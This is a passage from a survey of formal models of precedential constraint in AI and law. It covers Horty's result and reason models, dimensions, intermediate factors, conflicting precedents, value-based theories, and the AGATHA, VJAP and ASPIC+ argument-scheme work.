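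Mullins hesitates to make this a strict requirement, because a reason would then bind courts beyond the facts of the cases that established it. A court could still reinterpret one case and not the other, but it would find that hard to justify and might look opportunistic. On this view, the reasons courts give constrain later courts through the need for a coherent explanation rather than through the logic of the model.

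A more basic difficulty in applying the reason model to real cases is identifying the court's reason. Lamond thinks that later courts usually construct the ratio from the decision, whereas Horty and Bench-Capon assume that the reason is plain. CATO's case base lists the factors and the winner of each case, so a program could apply the result model to it directly. But it does not list the court's reason, so to apply the reason model, someone would first have to read the opinions and decide which of the winner's factors the court had relied on.

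## Matters of degree, intermediate concepts and conflicting precedents

Horty's result and reason models start from a flat list of factors and a case base without contradictions. But real disputes can depend on how many people knew a secret or how long someone lived abroad. Judges also usually reach a verdict through intermediate conclusions, and they sometimes contradict earlier decisions. Researchers have extended the models to handle each of these complications.

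### Months abroad and other matters of degree

In CATO, the same factor, disclosure to outsiders (F10), can apply to a plaintiff who told seven outsiders about its product and to one who told 6,000. In 2001, Trevor Bench-Capon and Edwina Rissland argued for a return to HYPO's dimensions, because the parties may disagree about where the cut-off for a factor should be, and a program given only the factor cannot generate arguments about the cut-off.

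The a fortiori test carries over to dimensions easily. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, explains it with the question of whether someone who moved abroad has changed fiscal domicile. One dimension is the number of months spent abroad, and another is the percentage of income earned there. Higher values on either one favour a change. In the dimensional result model, a precedent p that side s won binds in the current case c if

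v(d, p) ≤ₛ v(d, c) for every dimension d,

where v(d, p) is the value of d in the precedent and ≤ₛ means "no more favourable to s than".

Suppose a court found that a woman who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 per cent of her income there had changed her domicile. A man with 36 months and 70 per cent must get the same result. The court need not reach that result for a man with 24 months and 75 per cent, because his stay was shorter than hers and, on this test, his higher foreign income cannot make up for that.

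### How the reason model collapsed

Suppose the court in the first case said that 12 months abroad was enough. The man with 24 months and 75 per cent should then win under the reason model, since he meets that threshold and is stronger on the only other dimension. But in Horty's first version of the model with dimensions, the precedent did not bind the court in his case.

This happened because Horty expressed reasons as statements that a value is at least as favourable to one side as some reference value. The same stay can then satisfy a reason for each side, such as "at least 12 months" for a change of domicile and "no more than 24 months" against it. A court that wants to rule against the man can cite the second reason. That reason did not apply to the woman in the precedent, who was away for 30 months, so the earlier court never weighed it and the new ruling is consistent with the precedent.

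A court can do the same whenever the current case is even slightly weaker than the precedent on any dimension, so the precedent binds only in a fortiori cases, as in the result model. Unlike with ordinary factors, a weakness in one side's case on these reference values automatically gives the other side a new reason. The collapse that Mullins describes requires courts to reread the precedent, but this one does not.

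In *Modifying the reason model*, Horty (2020) revised the definitions to keep the two models distinct. According to Prakken, the revised version avoids the odd result for the man with 24 months. It still requires a reference value for each reason and a decision about which side that value favours, and the court's opinion may not supply them.

Adam Rigoni's solution is to fix in advance which side each value favours. Every dimension has a switching point, which can be a range of values. In one of Prakken's examples, a stay of 18 months or more favours a change of domicile, six months or less favours no change, and anything in between favours neither. A stay of 24 months can then never be a reason against a change, even if the stay in the precedent was longer.

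Prakken doubts that knowledge engineers can usually identify switching points, because whether earning 60 per cent of one's income abroad favours a change of domicile may depend on the rest of the case. He cites Rissland and Ashley's view that the judge should decide this, not the knowledge engineer. Switching points also bring back part of the problem with factors, because someone has to choose a cut-off before the argument starts.

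Prakken's own model requires only that we know which direction on a dimension helps which side. The court's rule sets minimum values for some or all of the dimensions, and a later case that meets them must come out the same way. The models can be compared on the precedent with 30 months and 60 per cent, where the court's reason was that the stay lasted at least 12 months:

| Model | New case: 24 months, 75% | New case: 24 months, 50% |
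|---|---|---|
| Result model | Open | Open |
| Horty's first version with dimensions | Open | Open |
| Rigoni's, if 12 months or more favours change and less than 60% favours no change | Change required | Open |
| Prakken's | Change required | Change required |

The last column shows a disadvantage of Prakken's model. A court might reasonably think the drop to 50 per cent justifies an exception, but under the model it cannot distinguish the precedent on a dimension that the rule left out. Prakken considers letting courts distinguish a precedent whenever the new case is weaker on an omitted dimension, but the rule would then in effect cover every dimension. If courts could rely on any difference, even a rise to 75 per cent would be a ground for refusing the change. He suggests, without developing the idea, that analysts could say which side a value favours when this is clear and leave it open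 otherwise.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson object more generally, in *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, that two early formal accounts of dimensions effectively turned them back into factors, although courts sometimes have to balance dimensions against each other. If 30 months and 60 per cent was enough, perhaps 28 months and 90 per cent should be too. To justify that, a model has to specify how much extra income makes up for two fewer months, just as the sloping boundary in the police search example sets how much urgency makes up for a greater intrusion on privacy. This is a good objection, but a handful of precedents will rarely determine where such a boundary lies.

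### Ice cream and intermediate conclusions

Courts often decide a case in steps. They might first conclude that the plaintiff tried to keep its information secret, then that the information was a trade secret, and only then that the defendant is liable. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty ask whether later courts must respect the priorities set at each step (hierarchical constraint) or only those behind the final outcome (flat constraint). They illustrate the difference with an example about a family.

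Jo and Jack have two children, Emma and Max, who sometimes ask for ice cream. The parents agree that good behaviour at home counts in favour and misbehaviour at school counts against. They judge behaviour at home by whether the child tidied up. Folding clothes and making the bed count towards tidying up, and throwing toys on the floor counts against it. At school, being inattentive and interrupting the teacher count as misbehaviour, but turning in homework can outweigh them.

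Emma has folded her clothes and turned in her homework, but has thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo decides that Emma behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and that she can have ice cream because her behaviour at home matters more. Then Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream too.

| | What Jo's decision established | Must Jack say yes? |
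|---|---|---|
| Flat constraint | Folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive | No, because Max did none of these things |
| Hierarchical constraint | Behaving at home outweighs misbehaving at school | Yes |

Flat constraint can also be stricter than hierarchical constraint. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, turned in her homework and been inattentive, and Jo had decided that the homework was enough for good behaviour at school. Max has also folded his clothes and been inattentive, but he has not turned in his homework. Under flat constraint, folding clothes outweighs inattention, so Jack must say yes. Under hierarchical constraint, he may refuse because Max, unlike Emma, misbehaved at school.

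Bench-Capon thinks this second result may come from how Canavotto and Horty flatten the hierarchy. In his view, the homework should be part of Jo's reason because it neutralised the inattention. They reply that parents expect homework and do not reward it with ice cream. The homework only stops Emma's behaviour at school from counting against her, which makes it what the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls an enabler rather than a reason. They acknowledge that the standard reason model cannot represent enablers. In their example, the hierarchy shows which considerations are enablers and which are reasons.

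The larger disagreement is whether intermediate conclusions should bind at all. Bench-Capon accepts that decisions on issues bind, because issues come from legislation, leading precedents or authoritative commentaries, and judges have to resolve them. But he argues that the intermediate factors in programs like CATO are "products of the analysis performed by knowledge engineers", and that judges might not recognise them. Canavotto and Horty do not dispute this for trade secret law, but they are interested in normative reasoning more generally, and think people often broadly agree on intermediate concepts, such as the idea that making one's bed is part of tidying up. They add that base-level factors also lose their force if courts do not agree on them.

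Bench-Capon's objection is strongest when an analyst drew up the hierarchy after the decision, and weaker when the decision-maker stated the steps, as Jo did. A judge's written statement that one intermediate conclusion outweighed another seems as good a record of a priority as a statement about the final outcome. Whether an intermediate conclusion binds might therefore depend on what the court wrote rather than on how high the concept is in the hierarchy.

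### Combining precedents step by step

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, extend the result model to hierarchies. In their definition, the case base requires a conclusion in the current case if the court has already reached it there, or if some precedent reached it and meets two conditions:

1. Every factor that supported the conclusion in the precedent is also present in the current case, or the case base requires it there.
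2. Every factor that opposes the conclusion in the current case, including any that the case base requires there, was also present in the precedent.

The definition is recursive, so a program can apply it level by level through the hierarchy until it reaches the base-level factors, which have to come from the facts.

Suppose a plaintiff had a confidential relationship with the defendant and tried to keep its information secret, but nobody has decided whether the information was a trade secret. In one precedent, the plaintiff had a confidential relationship and a trade secret, and won. In another, the court held that the information was a trade secret because the plaintiff had tried to keep it secret, although it was known or available elsewhere. The second precedent establishes that the current plaintiff has a trade secret, so the first requires a decision in the plaintiff's favour.

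The second precedent can be used this way even if its plaintiff lost on other grounds. But the defendant can defeat the argument if the information in that precedent was not known or available elsewhere. Suppose competitors already know the current plaintiff's information, and a third precedent requires the court to classify such information as known or available. The current case then has an opposing factor that the second precedent lacked, so that precedent no longer binds.

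This definition also captures some of CATO's downplaying, because a difference lower in the hierarchy stops mattering if both cases agree on the conclusion above it. But van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate this with one plaintiff who made efforts to maintain secrecy and another whose information was valuable, and treat both plaintiffs as having a trade secret. CATO would avoid this comparison, because the law requires both secrecy efforts and valuable information. Links that only support or oppose a conclusion cannot express this requirement. The model's results satisfy it only if no precedent in the case base found a trade secret when either element was missing.

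Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis, later combined hierarchies and dimensions in a single version of the result model.

### When precedents conflict

The following three cases come from Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*:

| Case | Pro-plaintiff factors | Pro-defendant factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
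| 1 | Security measures | Reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Security measures, deception | Reverse-engineerable | Defendant |
| 3 | Security measures, deception | Reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | Undecided |

The plaintiff in case 2 had a stronger claim than the plaintiff in case 1 but lost, so the two decisions contradict each other. Both also apply to case 3. Under case 1, the plaintiff should win, because the plaintiff in case 3 has deception as an additional strength and no new weakness. Under case 2, the defendant should win, because the defendant in case 3 has disclosure as an additional strength and no new weakness.

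Horty's original reason model cannot help here. It permits only decisions that leave the case base consistent, and adding a decision cannot remove a contradiction that is already there. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a suggestion of Horty's that courts should instead avoid introducing new inconsistencies. Let inc(Γ) be the set of all pairs of reasons in a case base Γ that outrank each other. A court may then add a decision c if

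inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

Canavotto proves that under this rule a court always has at least one permitted decision and is never required to decide for both sides. She also gives a simpler test, which forbids a decision if at least one precedent defeats it and none supports it. A precedent defeats the decision if the other side won it for a reason that also applies in the current case, and the proposed reason was also present in the precedent. A precedent supports the decision if the same side won it for a reason that the proposed reason includes, and the precedent contained every opposing factor in the current case.

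In case 3, the court may find for the plaintiff because of the security measures, a decision that case 2 defeats but case 1 supports. It may also find for the defendant because the product was reverse-engineerable, a decision that case 1 defeats but case 2 supports. But it cannot find for the plaintiff on the ground of deception alone, because case 2 defeats that decision and case 1, which involved no deception, cannot support it. The conflicting precedents therefore allow either outcome but still limit the reasons the court can give.

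Conflicting precedents can also settle an outcome. In one of Canavotto's examples, Mr A spent only one month abroad and had a permanent job there, but a court refused to change his fiscal domicile because of the short stay. Mrs B had the same length of stay and a permanent job abroad, as well as a bank account there, and she won because of the job. These decisions conflict over whether the job outweighs the short stay. Mr C has the same short stay and kind of job, but he owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because Mr A's case defeats any decision in his favour and Mrs B's does not support one, since she had no house at home.

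When the precedents permit either outcome, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that fewer precedents defeat and at least as many support. This does not help in case 3, where each permitted decision has one precedent that defeats it and one that supports it. Counting precedents also gives some decisions extra weight simply because similar disputes came to court more often.

### Court rank and date

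Lawyers faced with conflicting precedents usually ask which courts decided them and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, added this information to formal models of precedent, and their 2025 paper develops it into a logic. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only earlier precedents from courts whose decisions bind the current court.
2. Remove any that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
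3. Remove any that the current court itself decided *per incuriam*, which means in disregard of a precedent that bound it.
4. From those that remain, follow the most recent decision of the highest court.

The second and third steps can depend on each other. A decision that seems to overrule a precedent does not do so if it was itself *per incuriam*, and a court may ignore a precedent that another court has already overruled. The program therefore has to trace chains of earlier decisions.

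Di Florio and colleagues use a simplified version of the courts of England and Wales. The Supreme Court can overrule itself, but the Court of Appeal and the High Court must follow their own decisions. Suppose the Court of Appeal decided case 1 and another decision, case 2, came later. Their definitions give the following winners in case 3:

| Court that decided case 2 | If the High Court decides case 3 | If the Court of Appeal decides case 3 |
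|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Defendant | Defendant |
| Court of Appeal | Defendant | Plaintiff |
| High Court | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |

The middle row is surprising because two courts that apply the same rules to the same facts reach opposite results. The Court of Appeal should have followed case 1 when it decided case 2, so it may now disregard case 2 as its own mistake. The High Court cannot disregard a higher court's mistake, so both decisions bind it and it follows the more recent one. Di Florio and colleagues base this limit on lower courts partly on *Cassell v Broome*, which treated the Court of Appeal as bound by a decision of the House of Lords even if that decision was *per incuriam*.

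The procedure can also end in a tie. The model may treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, since a court can hardly follow a ruling that has not been published yet. If two such decisions from the highest relevant court conflict, both outcomes remain possible.

### Consistency in real data

Researchers have also tested the models on datasets, treating each example as a precedent. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2024), an article with the same main title as the thesis, describes software that checks whether a set of cases is consistent and works out what those cases require in a new one. In tests on a series of datasets, the theory suited some kinds of data better than others.

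Van Woerkom's *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* tests an a fortiori model on data from COMPAS, a controversial program that predicts whether people will reoffend. The program's risk scores appeared highly inconsistent, meaning that people whose recorded features pointed to a higher risk could receive lower scores than others. Van Woerkom argues that this is because the dataset lacks important information that COMPAS used, so two people can look alike in the data but differ in ways that affected their scores.

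These results do not show how often courts contradict each other, because the scores come from a program, not from judges. The share of cases involved in a conflict can exaggerate the number of errors. If one person with a very long criminal record received the lowest score by mistake, that entry would conflict with every less serious case that scored higher. Missing information can also make court decisions look inconsistent. For example, the defendant in case 2 above may have won because of something that the four factors leave out.

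## Purposes and values behind the factors

A list of factors also leaves out why each factor matters. In the early 1990s Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, criticised HYPO-style programs for omitting this information. Bench-Capon reviews their three papers on the subject in *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner*. The 1991 paper dealt with the procedural setting of a decision, and the 1995 paper with how legal doctrine changes. The 1993 paper, on the purposes of the law, has greatly influenced later research.

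Berman and Hafner began their criticism with cases that no precedent covers. A program that compares factors can list every difference between a new case and the old ones, but it has no basis for deciding which differences should prevail. Berman and Hafner proposed consulting the purposes of the law and asking what a decision for each side would encourage or protect.

### A fox, some ducks and a shoal of fish

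They illustrated this with three cases about wild animals, which researchers in AI and law have used ever since. In *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805), Post was hunting a fox on open land with a horse and hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post lost because he had never had possession of the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707), Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his own pond and shooting them. Hickeringill maliciously scared them away with guns, and Keeble won although he had not yet caught the ducks. In *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844), both sides were commercial fishermen, and Young lost although he was already closing his net around some fish when Hitchens sped into the gap, spread his own net and took them.

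If *Young* is treated as undecided and the other two cases as precedents, neither precedent settles it a fortiori. Young's claim is stronger than Post's because he was earning a living, but weaker than Keeble's because he was not on his own land and his rival was also earning a living. HYPO's test of which precedent is more on point gives the wrong answer, because it favors Young, who lost. *Keeble* shares two factors with *Young*, the lack of possession and the plaintiff's livelihood, while *Pierson* shares only the first, so *Keeble* trumps *Pierson*.

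Berman and Hafner attributed the decisions to a conflict of purposes. If only possession counts, the rule is clear (lawyers call this a "bright line"), so people know their rights and have less reason to sue. A court that rules for someone who was only chasing an animal makes the rule less clear, so it needs a good reason. Hunting vermin was not a good enough reason in *Pierson*, but protecting a livelihood was in *Keeble*. In *Young*, a ruling for the plaintiff would have made the rule less clear only to protect one fisherman's livelihood against another's.

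### Building a theory from cases

Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, turn this kind of explanation into a formal method. They divide a legal dispute into several levels. Lawyers first cite factors, and if these conflict, they cite precedents in which courts weighed similar factors. If the precedents differ from the current case, the lawyers have to argue about whether the differences matter, which depends on the values the law should promote. Any disagreement that remains is political or moral, because the judge's role is to apply the community's priorities among values.

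Bench-Capon and Sartor describe the animal cases with four factors and three values:

| Factor | Favours | Value promoted | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff had no possession | Defendant | Less litigation | All three |
| The plaintiff was earning a living | Plaintiff | Productivity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| The plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Property | *Keeble* |
| The defendant was earning a living | Defendant | Productivity | *Young* |

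A disputant then constructs a theory in five steps:

1. Choose which cases and factors to include.
2. Turn each factor into a defeasible rule, such as "if the plaintiff had no possession, the defendant wins". Rules that favour the same side can be merged into one with several conditions.
3. Find preferences between rules in the decided cases. If two conflicting rules applied in a case, the rule for the winning side outranks the other.
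4. Infer preferences between values. If val(r) is the set of values promoted by the factors in a rule r, then r₁ > r₂ if and only if val(r₁) > val(r₂).
5. Use the value preferences to rank rules that no court has compared, and apply the result to the current case.

The first three steps resemble Prakken and Sartor's earlier method of rewriting precedents as rules with priorities, which used no values. The last two allow a decision to guide comparisons between factors it did not involve. In trade secret law, for example, nondisclosure agreements (F4) and noncompetition agreements (F13) both relate to respect for confidentiality. Disclosures to outsiders (F10) and a complete lack of security measures (F19) both relate to whether the plaintiff made reasonable efforts at secrecy. If a court holds that F4 outweighs F10, then confidentiality outranks reasonable efforts, and F13 should outweigh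 F19 even if no court has compared them.

A theory explains a decision if one of its rules gives the right outcome and no conflicting rule defeats it. When two conflicting rules apply and neither outranks the other, they defeat each other and the case remains unexplained.

### Arguing about the fish

In *Young*, the defendant can start with a simple theory that contains *Pierson* and the rule that a plaintiff without possession loses. The theory needs no preferences.

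The plaintiff then adds *Keeble* and the rule that a plaintiff wins if they are earning a living. Both rules applied in *Keeble* and the plaintiff won, so the livelihood rule outranks the possession rule, and the value of productivity outranks that of less litigation. Young should therefore win too. This theory is better than the defendant's because it explains both *Pierson*, where the livelihood rule did not apply, and *Keeble*.

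The defendant can answer by adding one of the factors that the plaintiff ignored:

| | If the defendant adds the plaintiff's land | If the defendant adds his own livelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Preference taken from *Keeble* | Productivity and property together outrank less litigation | Productivity outranks less litigation |
| Preference needed to win *Young* | Less litigation outranks productivity | Less litigation and productivity together outrank productivity |
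| Result if Keeble had trapped ducks on common land | The defendant wins | The plaintiff wins |

Neither precedent supports the preferences in the second row. Bench-Capon and Sartor call such preferences arbitrary, because a disputant adds them only to get the desired result. But the one in the right-hand column is much easier to accept, since it means only that promoting two good things is better than promoting one. They do not make this a general rule, because some values may interfere with each other. They say Berman and Hafner thought that the judges in *Young* reasoned this way, and that Keeble's ownership of the land played no significant role.

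Bench-Capon and Sartor also suggest criteria for choosing between theories. A good theory explains many precedents, contains no contradictory preferences, and relies on few arbitrary ones. It should also be simple, but a theory with few factors is easy to attack. The plaintiff's theory left out the land, so the defendant could use the land to reinterpret *Keeble*. Whether a theory should include a factor depends partly on whether the courts relied on that factor, which someone has to find out by reading the decisions.

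### AGATHA's search for theories

In *AGATHA*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2006) automated theory construction by treating it as a game. Their program plays both sides of a dispute about one chosen case, the seed case. The players can cite, counter and distinguish precedents as in HYPO. They can also follow a distinction with an arbitrary preference, or argue from all the factors of the seed case and a preference between their values. Each move changes the theory, and the program discards any theory under which the player who just moved would lose the seed case.

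For the animal cases, AGATHA produced ten theories, including the four that Bench-Capon and Sartor had worked out by hand. Some of the ten had identical preferences. Trade secret law was harder. Starting from the dispute over Mason's cocktail, the program generated 106 theories using four precedents and 2,855 using eight.

To avoid generating so many theories, Chorley and Bench-Capon wrote a second program, ETHEL, to score each one. A theory scores well if it is simple, gives the right result in many of the known cases, and leaves the opponent without a reply. It also scores higher the further it is into the game. AGATHA can then develop only the most promising theories, using a version of A*, a standard search method. With eight precedents, this reduced the number of theories from 2,855 to 36, and the best of the 36 was only slightly worse than the best of the full set.

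According to Bench-Capon's survey, AGATHA's best theory from exhaustive search got 30 of 32 trade secret cases right (94 per cent), and its best from A* search got 29 (91 per cent). These scores are close to IBP's, and AGATHA achieved them without IBP's ready-made division of the law into issues. But IBP predicted each case from the others, whereas AGATHA's best theory was selected and scored on the same 32 cases. A search through thousands of theories is likely to find some that fit 32 cases well by luck. The scores therefore show that theories of this kind can summarise past decisions, but not how well they would predict new ones.

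The quality of the theories also depended heavily on the seed case. Chorley and Bench-Capon got their best combined result, 31 of 33 cases, from Technicon, which has four pro-plaintiff factors and three pro-defendant ones. Ferranti is lopsided, with one pro-plaintiff factor and four pro-defendant ones, and in such a case one player soon runs out of moves. Its best theory explained only eight cases at first, and 24 after they added the factors that the game had not used.

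They also found that AGATHA did better when it could cite any precedent than when it could cite only the most on-point ones. With the cocktail case as the seed, the best theory explained 31 of the 33 cases when AGATHA could cite any precedent, and 27 when it could not. They suggest that a precedent may be very relevant to one part of a dispute even if it is otherwise quite different, which was also the reason for dividing disputes into issues.

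### Too many theories for too few cases

The table of replies in *Young* illustrates a more general problem. Both of the defendant's theories explain all three animal cases, but they give different results for a duck trapper on common land. A decision about such a trapper would settle that question, but the same problem could then arise with other combinations of values.

One reply is that a model of legal argument should allow people to rank values differently. *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, relates arguments to values so that people can disagree rationally. Two lawyers may accept the same facts and precedents but rank productivity and legal certainty differently, without either making a mistake in logic. Bench-Capon and Sartor add that arbitrary preferences at least make the disagreement explicit, so a judge can see what they must decide.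 This is a good defence of the model as an account of argument, but it is less help to a judge who wants to know what the precedents require, because the values may add nothing to the precedents on that question.

Another problem is that analysts choose the values after they know the outcomes of the cases. With four factors, three values and three decisions, it would be surprising if they could not find an explanation that fits. Bench-Capon and Sartor compare a preference taken from a precedent to a scientific theory based on observations, but a scientist can usually collect more observations to test a theory.

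The judges' opinions provide some independent evidence. In *Pierson*, for instance, a dissenting judge argued that fox hunting was so useful to society that the law should protect it, so the value of the activity was part of the dispute. But the opinions come from two countries and span 137 years. Applying a single ranking of values to all three cases requires assuming that an English court in 1707 and a New York court in 1805 had the same priorities. Berman and Hafner later stressed that legal doctrine changes over time.

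### How much of a value is at stake

Ranking values also ignores how strongly a decision promotes each one. Suppose a plaintiff with a nondisclosure agreement (F4) loses because of disclosures to outsiders (F10). Another plaintiff, who made the same kind of disclosures but has both a nondisclosure agreement and a noncompetition agreement (F13), wins. These decisions are easy to reconcile, since the second plaintiff had a stronger case. But both agreements promote the same value, confidentiality, so val(r) is the same set for both plaintiffs. Under Bench-Capon and Sartor's definitions, the first decision means that reasonable efforts outrank confidentiality and the second means the opposite, so a theory containing both preferences is inconsistent.

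The earlier inference from F4 and F10 to F13 and F19 is doubtful for a similar reason. A complete lack of security measures is a much more serious failure than a few disclosures to outsiders, and IBP treats that lack as a knock-out factor. A court could easily think confidentiality matters more than reasonable efforts when comparing F4 with F10, but not when comparing F13 with F19.

Bench-Capon and Sartor partly anticipated this difficulty. The factor "no possession" treats a hunter who has only seen the fox like one who has mortally wounded it, so they sketch an extended model with a dimension for the hunter's control over the animal. The dimension runs from no contact, through seeing, starting, wounding and mortally wounding the animal, to capture. If courts protected hunters who had only seen an animal, anyone who missed one could sue whoever caught it. The more control the hunter has,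 the less a ruling in his favour encourages such lawsuits, and the more surely it protects property.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR*, go further and argue that values have several roles, so one ranking for a whole area of law is not enough. Some values are joint requirements, like the worth of a trade secret and the owner's efforts to protect it, and ranking them makes no sense. Sometimes one value overrides another. For example, even very valuable information loses protection if competitors can obtain it legitimately. In other cases a court has to trade off amounts, as it might with months abroad and foreign income in a dispute about fiscal domicile. They therefore allow different preferences at different points in the tree of concepts. This is more realistic, but it gives the analyst more preferences to justify.

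### VJAP: learning the weights

*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016), a dissertation supervised by Kevin Ashley, presents VJAP, a program that learns from past cases how much a fact matters to a value. This amount depends on the other facts of the case, which Grabmair illustrates with a park that bans animals. A guide dog should be let in because its training removes nearly all the danger that it will bite someone, but a trained horse should stay out because training does not stop it from leaving waste on the paths.

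VJAP uses four values: protecting property, protecting confidentiality, fair competition, and keeping public information usable. It divides a trade secret claim into issues, much as IBP does, and then works as follows:

1. Each factor has effects on one or more values, and each effect has a numerical weight.
2. If the factors on an issue conflict, the program compares the weights on each side. It can also argue that a party's strength on one issue makes up for weakness on another.
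3. It looks for precedents with a similar trade-off. Additional factors in either case can make the analogy stronger or weaker.
4. It connects all these arguments in a graph, calculates how much confidence each one deserves, and uses the result to predict the winner.
5. It writes out the arguments for its prediction as text.

To learn the weights, the program adjusts them repeatedly and keeps looking for values that give better predictions of past cases.

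Grabmair relates this approach to a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy for weighing two principles, i and j, in a particular case:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

In this formula, I is how seriously a decision would interfere with a principle, W is the principle's abstract importance, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Principle i prevails if the result is greater than 1. Suppose i is twice as important as j, but the interference with j is four times as serious and the facts are equally certain. The result is 2/4, or 0.5, so j prevails even though it is less important. Ranking the two principles by importance alone would always favor i. VJAP also compares how strongly the facts of the case affect each side's values, although it does not calculate this formula.

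Grabmair (2017) reports in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* that VJAP's predictions on a limited dataset were "competitive with common machine learning models". This is encouraging because those models, unlike VJAP, do not produce legal arguments. However, Grabmair cautions in his dissertation that the comparison was not statistically rigorous, because the cases, drawn from the collection used for IBP, were few and not a random sample.

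Learned weights solve the problem of the two agreements, because a second agreement can add to the weight of the first. But they leave the problem of rival theories, since many sets of weights may predict a small collection of cases equally well. Learned weights are also harder to defend in court. A lawyer who claims that productivity matters more than avoiding litigation can cite *Keeble* and explain why. If the outcome depends on whether an effect has a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, the lawyer can cite only the program's fit to past outcomes, and no judge has endorsed either number.

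## Argument schemes for citing and distinguishing cases

An argument scheme is a pattern of defeasible argument with explicit premises, a conclusion, and a list of critical questions that an opponent can ask. Because the premises are explicit, a lawyer can dispute them, which is not possible with a learned weight. In an argument from expert opinion, for example, the premises are that a person is an expert and that this person asserts something, and the conclusion is that the assertion is probably true. One critical question is whether the person is an expert in the right field. Many of these schemes come from the philosopher Douglas Walton. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe his influence on the field in *Argumentation Schemes in AI and Law*.

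CATO already had a list of argument moves, such as distinguishing a precedent and downplaying the distinction, but the list does not specify what each move assumes or how a reply affects the argument it answers. CATO prints the arguments for both sides and leaves the reader to judge how they fit together. An argument scheme states every premise explicitly, so an opponent can deny it, and specifies which part of an argument each reply attacks. A program can then work out which arguments survive.

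### Three ways to attack an argument

Most of the formal work on these schemes uses ASPIC+, a general framework for building and evaluating arguments. The framework is not specific to law; *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, uses it for moral decisions.

An argument in ASPIC+ starts from premises and applies strict or defeasible rules to them. If the premises of a strict rule are true, its conclusion must be true. All premises can be challenged except axioms.

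Suppose Mason's lawyer argues that the distillery's agent called the cocktail recipe a secret formula, so the agent knew it was confidential. The distillery could attack this argument in three ways:

- **Undermining** attacks a premise. The agent never said it.
- **Rebutting** attacks a conclusion. The agent had seen the recipe in a magazine, so he did not think it was confidential.
- **Undercutting** attacks the step from premise to conclusion. The agent was joking, so the remark is no evidence of what he knew.

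A successful attack is called a defeat. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target, so these attacks require a ranking of the arguments. An undercut needs no ranking because it states an exception to the rule used in the target argument.

A program can find the surviving arguments by first accepting every argument that nothing defeats. It rejects whatever those arguments defeat, then accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeats this until nothing changes. Two arguments that defeat each other may both remain undecided. The program can then list the alternative positions someone could consistently hold, which logicians call preferred extensions. Each is a set of arguments that do not defeat one another and that together defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. No further arguments can be added to the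 set without breaking one of these conditions.

### From shared factors to a decision

In 2011, Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, rewrote CATO's moves as schemes that would fit ASPIC+. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, then worked out the full formal version. Two linked schemes do most of the work. In the main scheme, a plaintiff argues:

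1. The current case and the precedent share the pro-plaintiff factors P.
2. They also share the pro-defendant factors D.
3. P outweighs D.
4. Therefore, the plaintiff should win the current case.

The third premise needs support, which comes from the preference scheme:

1. The two cases share P and D.
2. The plaintiff won the precedent.
3. Therefore, P outweighs D.

This conclusion is often stronger than the precedent supports, because the earlier plaintiff may have had other strengths besides P. Bench-Capon objected to the same step when Prakken and Sartor broadened a precedent's rule by deleting conditions. Here the step is explicitly defeasible, and the defendant can attack it by pointing to any strengths that P leaves out.

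CATO's definition of a distinction covers two situations, and the schemes separate them. If the defendant has an extra factor in the current case, this undercuts the main scheme, because even if P outweighs D, the court must now weigh more than D. If the plaintiff had an extra factor in the precedent, this undercuts the preference scheme, because P might not have outweighed D without that factor. The defendant can also cite a counter-example, a precedent with both P and D that the defendant won. A counter-example rebuts the claim that P outweighs D, so its success depends on how the two precedents rank.

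Downplaying becomes an undercut of the distinction. The plaintiff needs another factor that shares an ancestor with the distinguishing factor in CATO's factor hierarchy. It can either substitute for the distinguishing factor or cancel it:

| Distinction | What can substitute | What can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant has an extra factor in the current case | A related pro-defendant factor in the precedent | A related pro-plaintiff factor in the current case |
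| The plaintiff had an extra factor in the precedent | A related pro-plaintiff factor in the current case | A related pro-defendant factor in the precedent |

Prakken and colleagues add two schemes that let the plaintiff mention any remaining strengths. These schemes are logically redundant, since they repeat all the premises of the main scheme and reach the same conclusion. Their purpose is to reassure the judge that the decision is not close.

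### Mason's cocktail, argued to the end

Prakken and colleagues test the schemes on Mason's dispute with the Jack Daniel's distillery. The precedent is a case won by Bryce, a software company with a method for designing information systems. Bryce had presented the method to the defendants in the hope of a sale, and they then produced a manual that duplicated its procedures and forms.

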